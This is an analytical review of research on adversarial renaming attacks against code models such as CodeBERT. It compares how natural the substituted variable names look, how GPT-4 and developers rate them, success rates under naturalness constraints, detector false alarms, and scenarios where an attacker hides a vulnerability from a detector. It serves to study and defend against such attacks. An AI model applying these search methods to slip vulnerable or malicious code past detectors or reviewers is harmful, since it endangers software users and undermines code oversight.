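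About half the developers were volunteers, and the rest were Mechanical Turk workers who received a dollar each. Every pair had at least ten ratings. Wainakh and colleagues discarded raters who were far out of line with the others, and published a small, a medium and a large version of the benchmark, with the strictest filtering in the small one. The averages, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, separate the two ideas clearly:

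| Pair | Related | Similar | Similar in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| `substr`, `substring` | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| `count`, `total` | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| `setMinutes`, `setSeconds` | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| `rows`, `columns` | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.22 |

Wainakh and colleagues then tested five embeddings and two measures based on spelling. They scored each with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if a measure puts the pairs in the same order as the developers and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The best measure, a version of FastText, reached 0.74 for relatedness but only 0.38 for similarity and 0.36 for similarity in context. The spelling measures reached at most 0.49, 0.32 and 0.29, so for similarity the best embedding was only slightly better than comparing spelling.

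Part of the failure comes from embeddings that place opposites close together. The closest name to `minText` was `maxText`, both in FastText and in an embedding designed for code. FastText also missed synonyms that are spelled differently. Its nearest neighbours for `count` were names such as `countTbl` and `countInt`, while `total` wasn't in the top five. Combining all seven measures with facts such as the length of each name improved the correlation for similarity by 19% on the large benchmark, but it was still far below the correlation for relatedness.

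These results are most relevant to CODA and Strike, the two attacks that compare names using FastText. They are less direct evidence about ALERT, which uses CodeBERT's embeddings of names inside a program, because Wainakh and colleagues didn't test CodeBERT. The correlations may also overstate how well the measures work in an attack. The benchmark includes pairs as different as `re` and `destruct`, but an attack has to rank candidates that have already passed a filter, and these are harder to tell apart.

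### Comparing the new code with the old

Le-Cong and colleagues measured the predictability of the Java rewrites that their ten developers had rated. They used a 4-gram model and three large language models to compute cross-entropy, a per-token average that is lower when the model predicts the code better. The rewrites that developers called natural had higher cross-entropy than the unnatural ones, the opposite of what would be expected if predictable code were natural code.

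The cross-entropy of a rewritten method depends mostly on the original method. Values before and after the rewrite had a rank correlation of 0.96 to 0.99, depending on the model. A strange name in a very ordinary method can therefore score better than a sensible name in an unusual one.

To remove the effect of the original, Le-Cong and colleagues proposed a relative measure:

relative change = (H(new) − H(old)) / H(old)

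H is the cross-entropy. In the invented example used earlier, the cross-entropy of the line `if v > largest:` rose from 1.2 bits to 2.0 when `x7` replaced `largest`. Suppose a sensible renaming raises another line from 2.5 bits to 2.6. On cross-entropy alone, the line with `x7` looks more natural, since 2.0 is lower than 2.6. The relative changes are 0.8/1.2, or 67%, for `x7` and 0.1/2.5, or 4%, for the sensible name, which correctly ranks the sensible name as more natural. But the false name `smallest` raised the first line only to 1.4 bits, a change of 17%, so a misleading name can still score well on this measure.

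Le-Cong and colleagues evaluated both measures by AUC, the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms. AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen unnatural rewrite gets a worse score than a randomly chosen natural one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Measure | 4-gram | GPT-Neo | BLOOM | Code Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy of the new code | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
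| Relative change | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

The best combination has an AUC of 0.70, so it still puts three in ten such pairs in the wrong order. It could help someone discard the worst of a large batch of rewrites, but it is too weak to determine whether a particular name is natural. Among rewrites on which the developers split 3 to 2, the relative measure did not differ significantly between those the majority judged natural and those the majority judged unnatural.

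The influence of the original code would explain a score of about 0.5 for plain cross-entropy. It scored 0.40, so the unnatural rewrites must also have occurred more often in methods that were already predictable. Le-Cong and colleagues don't investigate why. One possibility is that methods with loops or `if` statements are more predictable than average. Developers most disliked rewrites of these statements, which can only occur in methods that contain them.

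The 0.70 figure covers all 18 kinds of rewrite, and there is no separate figure for renaming. Developers objected to restructured code far more often than to renamed code, so part of a measure's score could come simply from the difference between those two groups.

Le-Cong and colleagues also tested the relative measure in practice, using renamed programs as extra training data for RepairLLama, a program repair model. Adding the most natural fifth of the renamings raised the share of fixes that exactly matched the correct one from 73.0% to 80.3%, while adding all of them lowered it to 61.0%. This is encouraging, but the larger training sets contained more renamed programs as well as less natural ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of quantity from that of naturalness.

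*Does Language Model Surprisal Measure Code Comprehension?* (Casalnuovo, Devanbu and Morgan) provides independent evidence that differences in predictability matter to readers. Participants saw fragments of code that meant the same thing but differed in how predictable they were to a language model, and they took longer to answer correctly when the version was less predictable. Like the relative measure, this experiment compared versions of the same code, but it measured effort, and a reader can work slowly through code without finding it unnatural.

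### GPT-4 as a judge

A researcher can also ask a language model whether a name looks natural. Mu and colleagues had GPT-4 give each of more than 50,000 adversarial examples a single naturalness score from 1 to 5. The examples came from four attacks on CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART, in clone detection, vulnerability detection and summarization tasks.

The two attacks that choose names at random scored lowest, averaging 1.16 for MHM and 1.18 for WIR-Random. ALERT averaged 1.94, and Beam-Attack, which Du and colleagues introduced, averaged 2.33. Like Yang and colleagues' raters, GPT-4 rated ALERT above MHM, but it gave both much lower scores than they did.

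Six programmers with at least three years of experience scored the same kind of examples to check GPT-4's scores. On ALERT's examples, their scores matched GPT-4's exactly 49% of the time and came within one point 90% of the time. On MHM's examples, the figures were 86% and 100%.

Some of this agreement is expected by chance because GPT-4 rarely gave a score above 2. If two raters picked scores at random, in the proportions that GPT-4 used for ALERT's clone detection examples with CodeBERT, they would match exactly 43% of the time and come within one point 90% of the time. With the proportions for summarization, those figures would be 33% and 76%. The agreement on ALERT is probably better than chance, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 can reliably tell ALERT's better names from its worse ones.

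Mu and colleagues don't report how closely the six programmers agreed. They also told the programmers to disregard "the length of the answers", which suggests that the programmers may have read GPT-4's written explanations before scoring. If so, their scores weren't independent of GPT-4's.

GPT-4 is expensive to run on every program, so Mu and colleagues trained a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, on half of GPT-4's scores. They call the whole system EP-Shield. They compared the smaller model and seven older measures with the human scores on the other half of the examples. For measures where a lower value is supposed to mean more natural code, a correlation near −1 is a good result.

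| Measure | Better if | Spearman correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Share of identifiers changed | Lower | −0.19 |
| Share of tokens changed | Lower | −0.31 |
| Edit distance | Lower | −0.47 |
| Code similarity | Higher | 0.46 |
| CodeBERTScore (similarity of embeddings) | Higher | 0.48 |
| CodeBLEU (overlap in wording and structure) | Higher | 0.00 |
| Perplexity | Lower | −0.06 |
| EP-Shield's trained judge | Higher | 0.67 |

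Du and colleagues used the first four measures to compare the naturalness of attacks, and concluded that more effective attacks generally produce less natural code. The correlations give that conclusion some support, but a measure that correlates at 0.46 with human scores will often be wrong about individual programs. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* describes its human ratings as consistent with its code similarity scores, but it compares the averages of a few attacks, which is an easier test than ranking individual programs.

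The perplexity result fits Le-Cong and colleagues' finding. If Mu and colleagues computed perplexity for the altered program alone, as the measure's name suggests, it would mostly reflect how predictable the original program was. They didn't test the change in perplexity relative to the original, so −0.06 may understate how well predictability agrees with developers' judgments.

The trained judge did best, but the comparison favours it. It had learned from GPT-4's scores for the same four attacks, and the human raters may have seen GPT-4's reasons. Two of the four attacks also pick names at random, so a measure could correlate well with the human scores just by detecting random names, and still rank the ALERT examples poorly. On the ALERT examples alone, the trained judge matched the human score exactly 55% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4 did.

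### Two ratings of ALERT, two points apart

GPT-4 rated ALERT's names about two points lower than developers did in ALERT's own study. Developers in the CODA study rated ALERT's names even higher than those in ALERT's study did.

| | Yang and colleagues | Tian and colleagues | Mu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT's average | 3.95 | About 4.5 | 1.94 |
| Raters | Four programmers | Four programmers | GPT-4, checked by six programmers |
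| What the score covers | Looks natural, preserves the meaning | Natural in context, preserves the meaning | Suits its role, looks like an experienced programmer's choice |
| Programs | 100 C functions of up to 200 tokens | 150 programs from five tasks | Part of a set of over 50,000, from three tasks |
| Victim models | Based on CodeBERT or GraphCodeBERT | CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5 | CodeBERT, CodeGPT, PLBART |

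GPT-4 may score examples lower than people do, but that can't account for the whole gap unless seeing GPT-4's answers pulled the human scores down. In Mu and colleagues' check of ALERT's examples, 49% of the human scores matched GPT-4's, 41% differed by one point, and 10% differed by more. Even if every human score that differed was higher, and the last group differed by the maximum of four points, the human average would exceed GPT-4's by only 0.41 + 0.10 × 4, or 0.81. That would make it about 2.75, assuming that GPT-4's average for the checked examples was also 1.94.

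Differences in task and victim model don't seem to explain it either. Mu and colleagues used nine combinations, and ALERT's average ranged only from 1.40 to 2.17. Tian and colleagues used 15 combinations and got an overall average of 4.5. Both studies include clone detection, which supplied a fifth of Tian and colleagues' programs. Those programs must have averaged at least 2.5, even if all the others scored 5. GPT-4's averages for clone detection were between 1.65 and 1.69.

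The functions in Yang and colleagues' sample could still have been unusually easy to attack, and so have needed fewer new names. Mu and colleagues' results offer some support, because ALERT's names tended to score higher where it succeeded more often. Their average score ranged from 1.40 for vulnerability detection with CodeBERT, where ALERT succeeded 1.67% of the time, to 2.17 for summarization with PLBART, where it succeeded 59.43% of the time. The latter rate is slightly above the 53.62% that Yang and colleagues report for CodeBERT on their vulnerability data, yet the names scored nearly two points lower than in their study. The comparison is rough because success means something different in summarization, but it suggests that easy programs account for only a small part of the gap.

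The remaining explanations are conjecture. The two studies asked different questions, so a name like `queue` could score well on Yang and colleagues' statement but worse on whether it suits the variable's role. Mu and colleagues' prompt also called the altered program adversarial, which could have led GPT-4 to look for faults. Yang and colleagues' raters knew that someone had changed the names, but the statement they rated didn't call the program adversarial. Nobody seems to have tried Mu and colleagues' prompt without that word.

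The two studies may not have tested exactly the same attack. Yang and colleagues report that ALERT succeeded against CodeBERT on 27.79% of clone detection examples, while Mu and colleagues report 11.07% using the same collection of code. The altered programs that Mu and colleagues print include renamed methods, whereas Yang and colleagues' tool renames only local variables. Mu and colleagues don't say which attack produced those programs, but if their version of ALERT could rename methods, the new names would be more conspicuous.

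A fairly small experiment could resolve much of this. Two groups of developers would rate the same ALERT examples, one using Yang and colleagues' statement and the other using Mu and colleagues' two criteria. Half of each group would be told that the code was adversarial. Until someone runs this experiment, the shared finding that ALERT's names are more natural than MHM's is much more reliable than either study's average rating.

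### Low scores and detections

Mu and colleagues conclude that over 80% of the examples from attacks such as ALERT are "detectable". They don't explain how they calculated this figure, but it is close to the share of ALERT's examples that GPT-4 rated 1 or 2. That share ranged from 70% to 96% across the nine combinations.

A low score from GPT-4 doesn't count as detecting an attack, because GPT-4 was given the original program for comparison and told that the other one was adversarial. A detector has to decide whether a program has been attacked from that program alone. Mu and colleagues recognize that only one version would be available in practice, and say that the prompt has to change accordingly.

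They did test how often the trained judge would raise a false alarm. They took 1,000 unaltered programs from each of the three datasets and counted those that scored at or below a threshold:

| Programs from | Score of 1 | 2 or less | 3 or less | 4 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | 2.44% | 6.07% | 15.44% | 64.30% |
| Summarization | 2.23% | 9.47% | 16.76% | 60.52% |
| Vulnerability detection | 0.58% | 3.91% | 7.29% | 62.27% |

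These figures also give a score for ordinary code, which the developer studies of ALERT lacked. Ordinary code averages 4.1 on the first two datasets and 4.3 on the third. The trained judge therefore scores real programs clearly higher than the attacks' output, although some of the difference may come from how the programs were presented, since an unaltered program has no second version to compare it with.

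Mu and colleagues suggest a threshold of 2, which would flag between 4% and 9% of clean programs. Whether that is acceptable depends on how common attacks are. In clone detection with CodeBERT, GPT-4 gave 92% of ALERT's examples a 1 or a 2. Suppose that a detector could catch the same 92% without any hints, and that it checks a million programs, of which one in 1,000 has been attacked.

- Of the 1,000 attacked programs, it flags 920.
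- Of the 999,000 clean programs, it flags 6%, or 59,940.
- It raises 60,860 flags in total, and 920/60,860, or about 1.5%, are correct.

Someone who investigated every flag would find one attack for every 66 programs. Flagging only programs with a score of 1 would hardly help. It would cut the false alarm rate to 2.44% but catch only 45% of the attacks, and about 1.8% of flags would be correct. With 92% of attacks still caught, half the flags would be correct only if the false alarm rate were below one in 1,000.

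The same detector would be much more useful where attacks are common. If one program in ten were adversarial, about 63% of its flags would be correct. If about six in every 100 were, half would be correct. A public service that people often try to fool might see rates like these, but a company checking its own employees' code presumably wouldn't.

False alarms also do less harm if no person has to investigate them. EP-Shield can replace suspicious names automatically and pass the program back to the victim model. With CodeBERT as the victim, this restored the right answer for 98.81% of attacked programs in clone detection and 95.93% in vulnerability detection. These results don't show that the new names are natural, because an attack depends on a particular name found by search, and many other names might undo it. Mu and colleagues measured the repair only on attacked programs. With one attack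 per 1,000 programs, nearly all the code that EP-Shield renamed would be clean, so a user would also need to know how often renaming clean code makes the victim model's answer worse.

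## How success rates change when names must be plausible

A naturalness constraint lowers an attack's success rate only if plausible names fool the model less often than the names it rules out. To measure the drop, an experimenter would run the attack twice with the same programs, victim model, search procedure and number of queries, allowing any legal name in the first run and only plausible names in the second. If the attack fooled the model on 300 of 600 programs in the first run and 180 in the second, the constraint would have lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points, a relative drop of 40%.

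Published experiments rarely isolate the effect of requiring plausible names. Most compare complete attacks that differ in both how they search and which names they allow, so the apparent drop in success rate depends heavily on the pair chosen.

### ALERT and a rival with the same names

Yang and colleagues report that ALERT beat MHM on every task they tried. Against CodeBERT, ALERT succeeded on 53.62% of programs in vulnerability detection, compared with 35.66% for MHM, and on 27.79% in clone detection, compared with 20.05%. A reader could easily conclude that requiring natural names doesn't lower success rates, or even that it raises them.

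But the version of MHM in that comparison takes its names from ALERT's candidate lists, so both attacks were under the same constraint. The original MHM, which can use a name like `qmp_async_cmd_handler`, appears only in the developer ratings, and the paper gives no success rate for it.

The comparison does measure the value of a better search. ALERT first hides each variable from the victim model to see how much the model relies on its name. It then goes through the variables from most to least influential, trying every permitted name for each and keeping the one that most reduces the model's confidence in the right answer. This greedy stage alone succeeded on 49.42% of the vulnerability programs. When it fails, ALERT switches to a genetic algorithm that recombines promising sets of renamings, which raised the rate to 53.62%. With the names held constant, changing the search raised the success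 rate by 18 points, as much as many of the gaps that people attribute to naturalness.

### Four renaming attacks on three models

Du and colleagues ran four renaming attacks against CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART on three tasks. MHM and WIR-Random choose new names at random, while ACCENT and ALERT choose from candidates similar to the old name. The figures for each task are averages over the three models.

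| Attack | Clone detection | Vulnerability detection | Summarization | Overall success | Queries per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | 45.6% | 37.3% | 90.6% | 57.83% | 1,614 |
| WIR-Random | 33.6% | 17.8% | 64.9% | 38.77% | 213 |
| ACCENT | 32.3% | 30.4% | 46.6% | 36.40% | 160 |
| ALERT | 10.1% | 8.8% | 42.2% | 20.32% | 1,946 |

Du and colleagues conclude that random replacement is the most effective strategy, and the overall column seems to support them. But the column doesn't show how much requiring plausible names lowers the success rate. ALERT's average is 37.5 points below MHM's, while ACCENT's is only 2.4 points below WIR-Random's. The two random attacks differ from each other by 19 points and the two constrained ones by 16, so something other than the constraint has a large effect.

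Much of the difference between MHM and WIR-Random probably comes from how they search. WIR-Random ranks the identifiers by how much the model relies on them, then goes through the list once. MHM can rename the same identifier more than once, and it makes over seven times as many queries. Comparing WIR-Random with ACCENT is fairer, since both make a single pass and use about 200 queries. Their results are nearly equal on clone detection. ACCENT, the constrained attack, does better by more than 12 points on vulnerability detection but worse by 18 on summarization. The constraint isn't the only difference between these two attacks, because ACCENT picks the most damaging of its candidates, while WIR-Random picks at random.

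Summarization also inflates the overall gap. Success on that task means a BLEU score of zero rather than a reversed verdict. On the two tasks with fixed answers, ACCENT averages 31% and WIR-Random 26%, but WIR-Random is higher in the overall column.

In another experiment, Du and colleagues varied the search while keeping the type of name roughly constant. Their attack, Beam-Attack, takes candidate names from CodeBERT much as ALERT does, but it explores several partly renamed programs at once and starts with identifiers in the kinds of statement that matter most for the task. Against CodeBERT, it succeeded on 22.43% of clone detection examples, compared with 14.48% for ALERT, and used fewer queries. ALERT's low scores are therefore partly due to its search, and a better search can recover some of the success lost by requiring plausible names.

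### One attack, three very different results

The choice of dataset and victim model can matter more than any of this. In vulnerability detection, ALERT's success rate against CodeBERT was 53.62% on the FFmpeg and QEMU functions, where CodeBERT was 63.76% accurate, but only 4.23% on Du and colleagues' Java test suite, where CodeBERT was 98.70% accurate. On Juliet, a second Java test suite, ALERT's success rate against CodeBERT was 0.14%, or about four of nearly 3,000 programs.

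CodeBERT's margins on the FFmpeg and QEMU functions are probably narrow, but that can't be the whole explanation. On the first Java test suite, MHM succeeded against the same highly accurate CodeBERT on 57.12% of programs. PLBART was even more accurate, at 99.52%, yet ALERT succeeded against it four times as often as against CodeBERT.

Du and colleagues suggest that MHM's stranger names may produce programs unlike anything in the victim's training data. That could explain why CodeBERT was so robust to plausible names and so vulnerable to random ones. A test suite is also likely to reuse a small stock of names, so a model could score 98.70% without learning to handle unfamiliar ones. Nobody seems to have tested this, but if it is true, a naturalness constraint would lower the attack's success rate especially sharply on such data, and the gap between 57% and 4% would be weak evidence about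 ordinary projects.

Clone detection shows how far results can differ even when the data and the victim are nominally the same. Three papers ran ALERT against CodeBERT on the same filtered selection from BigCloneBench, with 4,000 test pairs:

- Yang and colleagues report a success rate of 27.79%.
- Du and colleagues report 14.48%.
- Mu and colleagues report 11.07%.

CodeBERT's accuracy was between 96% and 98% in all three papers, so it doesn't explain the spread. Each team fine-tuned its own copy of the model, and small differences in training can move the boundary between "clone" and "not a clone". The teams may also have run slightly different versions of the attack. The order reverses when CodeGPT is the victim, with 6.59% for Du and colleagues and 13.02% for Mu and colleagues, so neither of the later set-ups was consistently harder than the other.

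Success rates also differ between closely related victim models. In Yang and colleagues' tests, GraphCodeBERT was about as accurate as CodeBERT on both tasks, but ALERT fooled GraphCodeBERT much more often than it fooled CodeBERT in vulnerability detection (76.95%) and much less often in clone detection (7.96%). A twofold difference between papers is therefore weak evidence about the effect of naturalness unless the same team produced both numbers.

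### The same search with and without the constraint

Results for MHM come closest to isolating the effect of the names across papers, because researchers have run this attack both with and without a plausibility constraint. With CodeBERT as the victim and the same selection of clone pairs, Du and colleagues measured a success rate of 47.13% for the original MHM, and Mu and colleagues measured 36.59%. With names from ALERT's lists, Yang and colleagues measured 20.05%. Wen and colleagues built similar lists and measured 22.71%.

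Depending on which figures one compares, the constraint lowers MHM's success rate by 14 to 27 percentage points, or by 38% to 57% in relative terms. The caution about comparing papers applies here too. The two teams that ran the original MHM printed programs with renamed methods, while Yang and colleagues renamed only local variables, so the unconstrained runs may have had more names to change. But those two teams also got much lower success rates for ALERT than Yang and colleagues did, so their set-ups don't seem to have been easier to attack in general.

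Wen and colleagues also made the comparison within a single study, running seven search procedures with three kinds of replacement name against CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 in four tasks. The first kind was random strings, such as `IXSfZ` for a variable called `pic`. The second was names chosen much as ALERT compiles its lists, such as `pc`. The third, such as `pics`, also came from CodeBERT's predictions, but they ranked these names by how similar the whole program remained to the original.

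The table gives success rates for the first two kinds of name and two of the searches, averaged over the three models. In authorship attribution, the model identifies who wrote a program, and in program classification, which problem the program solves.

| Task | Greedy, random strings | Greedy, similar names | Genetic, random strings | Genetic, similar names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship attribution | 50.61% | 52.07% | 63.59% | 59.65% |
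| Clone detection | 3.72% | 15.16% | 5.64% | 16.82% |
| Program classification | 58.98% | 52.15% | 72.54% | 55.99% |
| Vulnerability detection | 69.41% | 61.19% | 71.12% | 64.66% |
| Average | 45.68% | 45.14% | 53.22% | 49.28% |

Using similar names lowered the average success rate of the greedy search by half a point and that of the genetic algorithm by four. These averages are misleading because similar names greatly raised success rates on clone detection. On the other three tasks together, similar names lowered the success rate by about 5 points for the greedy search, 9 for the genetic algorithm and 14 for MHM. A short list of names seems to hurt a search that tries every name and keeps the best less than one that samples names at random.

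The greedy search made about four times as many queries with similar names as with random strings, and the constraint might have lowered its success rate more if the query budgets had been equal. The genetic algorithm's budgets were closer together, so its 9-point figure is more trustworthy.

In clone detection, names that look natural worked better for the attacker, and extra queries don't explain the difference. The greedy search used similar names and succeeded on 15.16% of programs with about 25,000 queries per program, while the genetic algorithm used random strings and succeeded on 5.64% with about 91,000.

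This seems to contradict Du and colleagues, whose random attacks did very well on clone detection, but "random" means different things in the two studies. MHM draws from names that programmers have used, so it can pick `qmp_async_cmd_handler` but not `IXSfZ`. In clone detection, where the task is to decide whether two methods do the same thing, a name from another context may help an attacker more than a meaningless string. This explanation is conjecture, but it fits the stronger effect of borrowed names on large language models.

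Among plausible names, there is also a trade-off between attack success and naturalness. The third kind of name, chosen by ranking candidates by whole-program similarity, raised the greedy search's average to 50.98%, higher than with random strings. Some of that gain must come from having more names to try, since these lists held up to 90 names and the others up to 30. Three developers rated a small sample of the authorship programs on a scale where 100% means that every program had unnatural names. Random strings scored at least 97%, the second kind of name between 6% and 10%, and the third between 21% and 35%. An attacker could therefore gain about six points of success by accepting somewhat odder names, but almost nothing on average by using random strings.

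RNNS also did better without its limits on similarity and length, although its unrestricted names were still real variable names, like MHM's. These experiments suggest that a constraint typically reduces an attack's successes noticeably when the alternative is any real variable name, and much less when the alternative is random strings.

### Counting only the successes that look natural

None of these constraints guarantees that people would accept the names. A stricter approach is to let an attack run as usual and then discard every success that a judge finds unnatural:

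filtered success rate = success rate × share of successes that pass the judge

Mu and colleagues reported each attack's success rate and the share of its successes that GPT-4 scored 3 or more for naturalness on a scale of 1 to 5. In clone detection with CodeBERT, ALERT succeeded 11.07% of the time, and 7.96% of those successes scored 3 or more. Counting only these lowers its success rate to about 0.9% (11.07% × 7.96%). MHM's rate falls from 36.59% to about 0.15%, because only 0.42% of its successes scored that high.

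| Attack | Success rate | Share scoring 3 or more | Filtered rate, 3 or more | Filtered rate, 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | 36.59% | 0.42% | 0.15% | 4.7% |
| WIR-Random | 28.70% | 0.89% | 0.26% | 5.3% |
| Beam-Attack | 17.52% | 14.12% | 2.5% | 11.9% |
| ALERT | 11.07% | 7.96% | 0.9% | 6.0% |

The filter reverses the ranking. MHM has the highest success rate of the four attacks before filtering but the lowest afterward, and an attacker would be better off with Beam-Attack when judged by the filtered rate. The smallest filtered rates are based on few programs, roughly 30 for ALERT and six for MHM.

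The filtered success rates depend heavily on the pass mark. If a score of 2 counts as a pass, ALERT keeps more than half of its successes and MHM keeps about one in eight. Nearly 47% of ALERT's successes scored exactly 2. GPT-4's scores matched human programmers' scores only about half the time on ALERT's examples. If one in ten of those 2s should have been a 3, ALERT's filtered rate would rise from 0.9% to 1.4%.

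Success rates also depend on the task. For summarization with CodeBERT, the same calculation gives 9.4% for ALERT, 19.1% for Beam-Attack and 1.2% for MHM. The models were much easier to fool under the BLEU criterion, so the attacks often succeeded with milder changes.

The 0.9% rate is a lower bound on the success rate of an attack that had to pass the GPT-4 filter, because running ALERT and discarding the results that fail the filter would achieve it. Such an attack might succeed more often, because ALERT stops as soon as the victim model errs. If the first name that works is `swapBlace`, ALERT reports it without testing whether `swapTile` would also work. The filter then counts the program as a failure, although a natural adversarial example may exist.

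A simple model shows how large the difference could be. Suppose that each program ALERT can fool has k names that work, and that each of them has a probability p of passing the judge, independently of the others. A search that stops at the first working name passes with probability p. One that continues through all k names passes with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.08 and k = 10, this is 57%, and ALERT's rate would be about 6% instead of 0.9%. Nobody has measured k, and the true figure could be lower because names that work in the same program are probably similar and would tend to pass or fail together.

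MHM provides some evidence of the same effect. Filtering the original MHM's results leaves a success rate of 0.15%, but when Yang and colleagues gave the same search a list of more plausible names, it succeeded on 20.05% of clone pairs. Even if only 7.96% of those successes passed GPT-4's check, the same share as for ALERT, the success rate would be 1.6%, about ten times the rate left by filtering afterwards.

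Building the judge into the search would give a direct answer, but cost may have discouraged researchers from trying. Mu and colleagues estimate that calling GPT-4 at every query of an ALERT attack would cost about $18 per adversarial example, at the prices they paid. Researchers could spend far less by calling GPT-4 only on names that have already fooled the victim model, and continuing the search if it rejects them. But such an attack could err in the other direction, because a search that tries many names until GPT-4 accepts one will tend to find names that GPT-4 overrates. People would therefore have to check the results.

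### Rewrites that nobody chose to do harm

An attack selects the worst name it can find, whereas Le-Cong and colleagues measured how often program repair tools change their answer when code varies in ways that developers consider natural. They tested the tools on their rule-based rewrites of buggy Java programs and used the ten developers' judgments to separate natural rewrites from the rest.

Natural rewrites accounted for 52.4% of the inputs that exposed instability in the tools, so excluding the other rewrites would remove almost half of the apparent failures. Natural rewrites made up just under 59% of all rewrites. If each unstable input corresponds to one rewrite, a natural rewrite was therefore about three-quarters as likely to expose instability as one that developers disliked or disagreed about.

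Natural rewrites alone changed the prediction for between 8.8% and 29.4% of the bugs, depending on the tool. Le-Cong and colleagues found that some of these changes were improvements, so the percentages aren't attack success rates. They also don't separate the effect of renaming variables from that of restructuring statements. The result does show that requiring naturalness wouldn't make these tools stable, even without an attacker choosing the rewrites.

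Success rates fell much further in research on English text. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms. People often judged that the altered texts no longer meant the same thing, and 38% of the alterations introduced grammatical errors. When the researchers tightened the similarity and grammar requirements to match human judgments better, the success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points.

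Human judgments determined how strict the limits were in that experiment, but not in the work on code. Calibrating ALERT's cut-off of 30 names and the 0.85 similarity limit in RNNS against human judgments might well reduce success by more than the experiments above suggest. There is also reason to expect a smaller fall in code than in English text. Replacing a word in a film review can change what the review says, and few words have exact synonyms. A variable can take any unused legal name without changing what the program does, and programmers accept many names for the same thing, so an attacker who needs only an unsuspicious name has more names to choose from than an attacker on English text has synonyms.

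### Newer attacks and newer models

An attacker who has to use plausible names can compensate by changing other parts of the code. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) reports that Strike, which rewrites a program's structure before renaming its identifiers, succeeded against CodeGPT on 32.45% of clone detection examples, compared with 12.49% for ALERT. Raters in the study gave Strike high scores for naturalness, so the extra successes don't seem to have required less natural code.

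Renaming still contributed more to Strike's success than structural changes did. Averaged over three tasks, Strike succeeded against CodeBERT 76.95% of the time. The rate fell to 63.04% without the structural changes and to 28.89% without the renaming. The pattern was the same for CodeGPT and CodeT5, although the difference was smaller. Strike's list of 30 names per identifier evidently still contains many effective ones.

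Strike reports an even higher success rate on vulnerability detection, 98.88% against CodeBERT, but it is unclear which data its figures describe. The paper says that the functions come from the C version of Juliet, yet the sizes of its training and test sets, and CodeBERT's accuracy of 63.76%, are identical to those that Yang and colleagues report for the FFmpeg and QEMU functions. In either case, CodeBERT was wrong on more than a third of the original programs, so the attack's success against it is weak evidence of how it would perform against an accurate model.

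The same paper tested two more recent models, StarCoderBase-1B and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B. Strike fooled Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 99.96% of the programs the model had classified correctly, and CODA fooled it on 96.18%. Both attacks change structure as well as names, and the model's accuracy before the attacks was only about 62%. The two models have between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than the systems most programmers now use, so the result shows mainly that a newer design doesn't protect a weak classifier.

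No published experiment seems to have run the same search on large language models with and without a naturalness constraint. The nearest evidence is a test by Spiess and colleagues, in which common names drawn at random barely affected Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell sharply, but it fell about as much when other changes left the names alone. A search would presumably find more damaging names than a random draw does, but it needs many attempts. Du and colleagues point out that attacks that need huge numbers of queries may be too expensive, or even impossible, against commercial models that charge per query. ALERT made nearly 2,000 queries per program and still had the lowest success rate of the four renaming attacks in their comparison, so a limit on queries could hurt a constrained attack more than the constraint does.

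## When a renamed program is a realistic threat

Plausible names usually fool a model less often than odd ones, so an attacker would restrict themselves to plausible names only if odd ones were likely to ruin the attack. The case for the naturalness constraint is that they would. It rests on three premises:

1. The attacker controls code that the model reads.
2. A person sees that code before it does harm.
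3. Odd names make that person reject it.

If all three premises hold, only attacks with natural-looking names matter. The premises best fit code review, the setting Yang and colleagues had in mind.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that anyone studying an attack for security reasons should name a real situation in which an attacker would face the same restrictions as in the experiment. Some attackers have to produce something that looks real to a person. Others only have to deliver a payload, such as a program that still does its damage, and some face no restrictions. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that an attacker could fool only with a change nobody could see, and found no compelling example. Being hard to notice often helped the attacker but wasn't essential.

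*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) treats plausibility as one of four constraints on attacks that alter real objects such as programs. It defines a plausible object as one that passes a set of tests, usually carried out by people, of whether it looks genuine. If nobody looks at the program, the set is empty and every name passes. Another constraint is robustness to preprocessing, meaning that the attack should survive ordinary clean-up of the input before the model processes it. Plausible names don't help with that, because a tool that replaced every local variable name with a placeholder would remove both `queue` and `qmp_async_cmd_handler`.

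### An attacker who writes the code

Attackers can easily supply the code a model analyzes. Anyone can propose a patch to an open-source project, and students and malware authors write their own programs. *Vulnerable Code Search* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists fraudulent repositories, malicious commits and compromised maintainers as ways to get altered code into a public collection.

It is less clear that anyone has used variable names this way. Yang and colleagues describe their attacker in a footnote as a malicious user who writes vulnerable code and doesn't want it identified. Du and colleagues describe someone who keeps a vulnerability in a program but gets the model to label the program safe. Both scenarios are hypothetical and show only that such an attack is possible.

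A more serious difficulty is that this attacker has far more control than the experiments allow. An attack such as ALERT receives a function from a test set and may change only its names. Someone who writes a vulnerable function from scratch can also restructure it or choose a different flaw. Gilmer and colleagues make the same complaint about malware detection research, where they find it implausible that malware authors would only modify a malicious program drawn at random when so many other changes would keep it working.

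That freedom helps an attacker because detectors already make mistakes. CodeBERT, for example, misclassified more than a third of the FFmpeg and QEMU functions. Suppose a detector misses 30% of vulnerable functions and an attacker has five to choose from. If the misses are independent, the chance that the detector passes at least one without any renaming is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Attack success rates leave out functions that the detector already misses, so they can understate how easily an attacker who can choose among programs gets a harmful one through.

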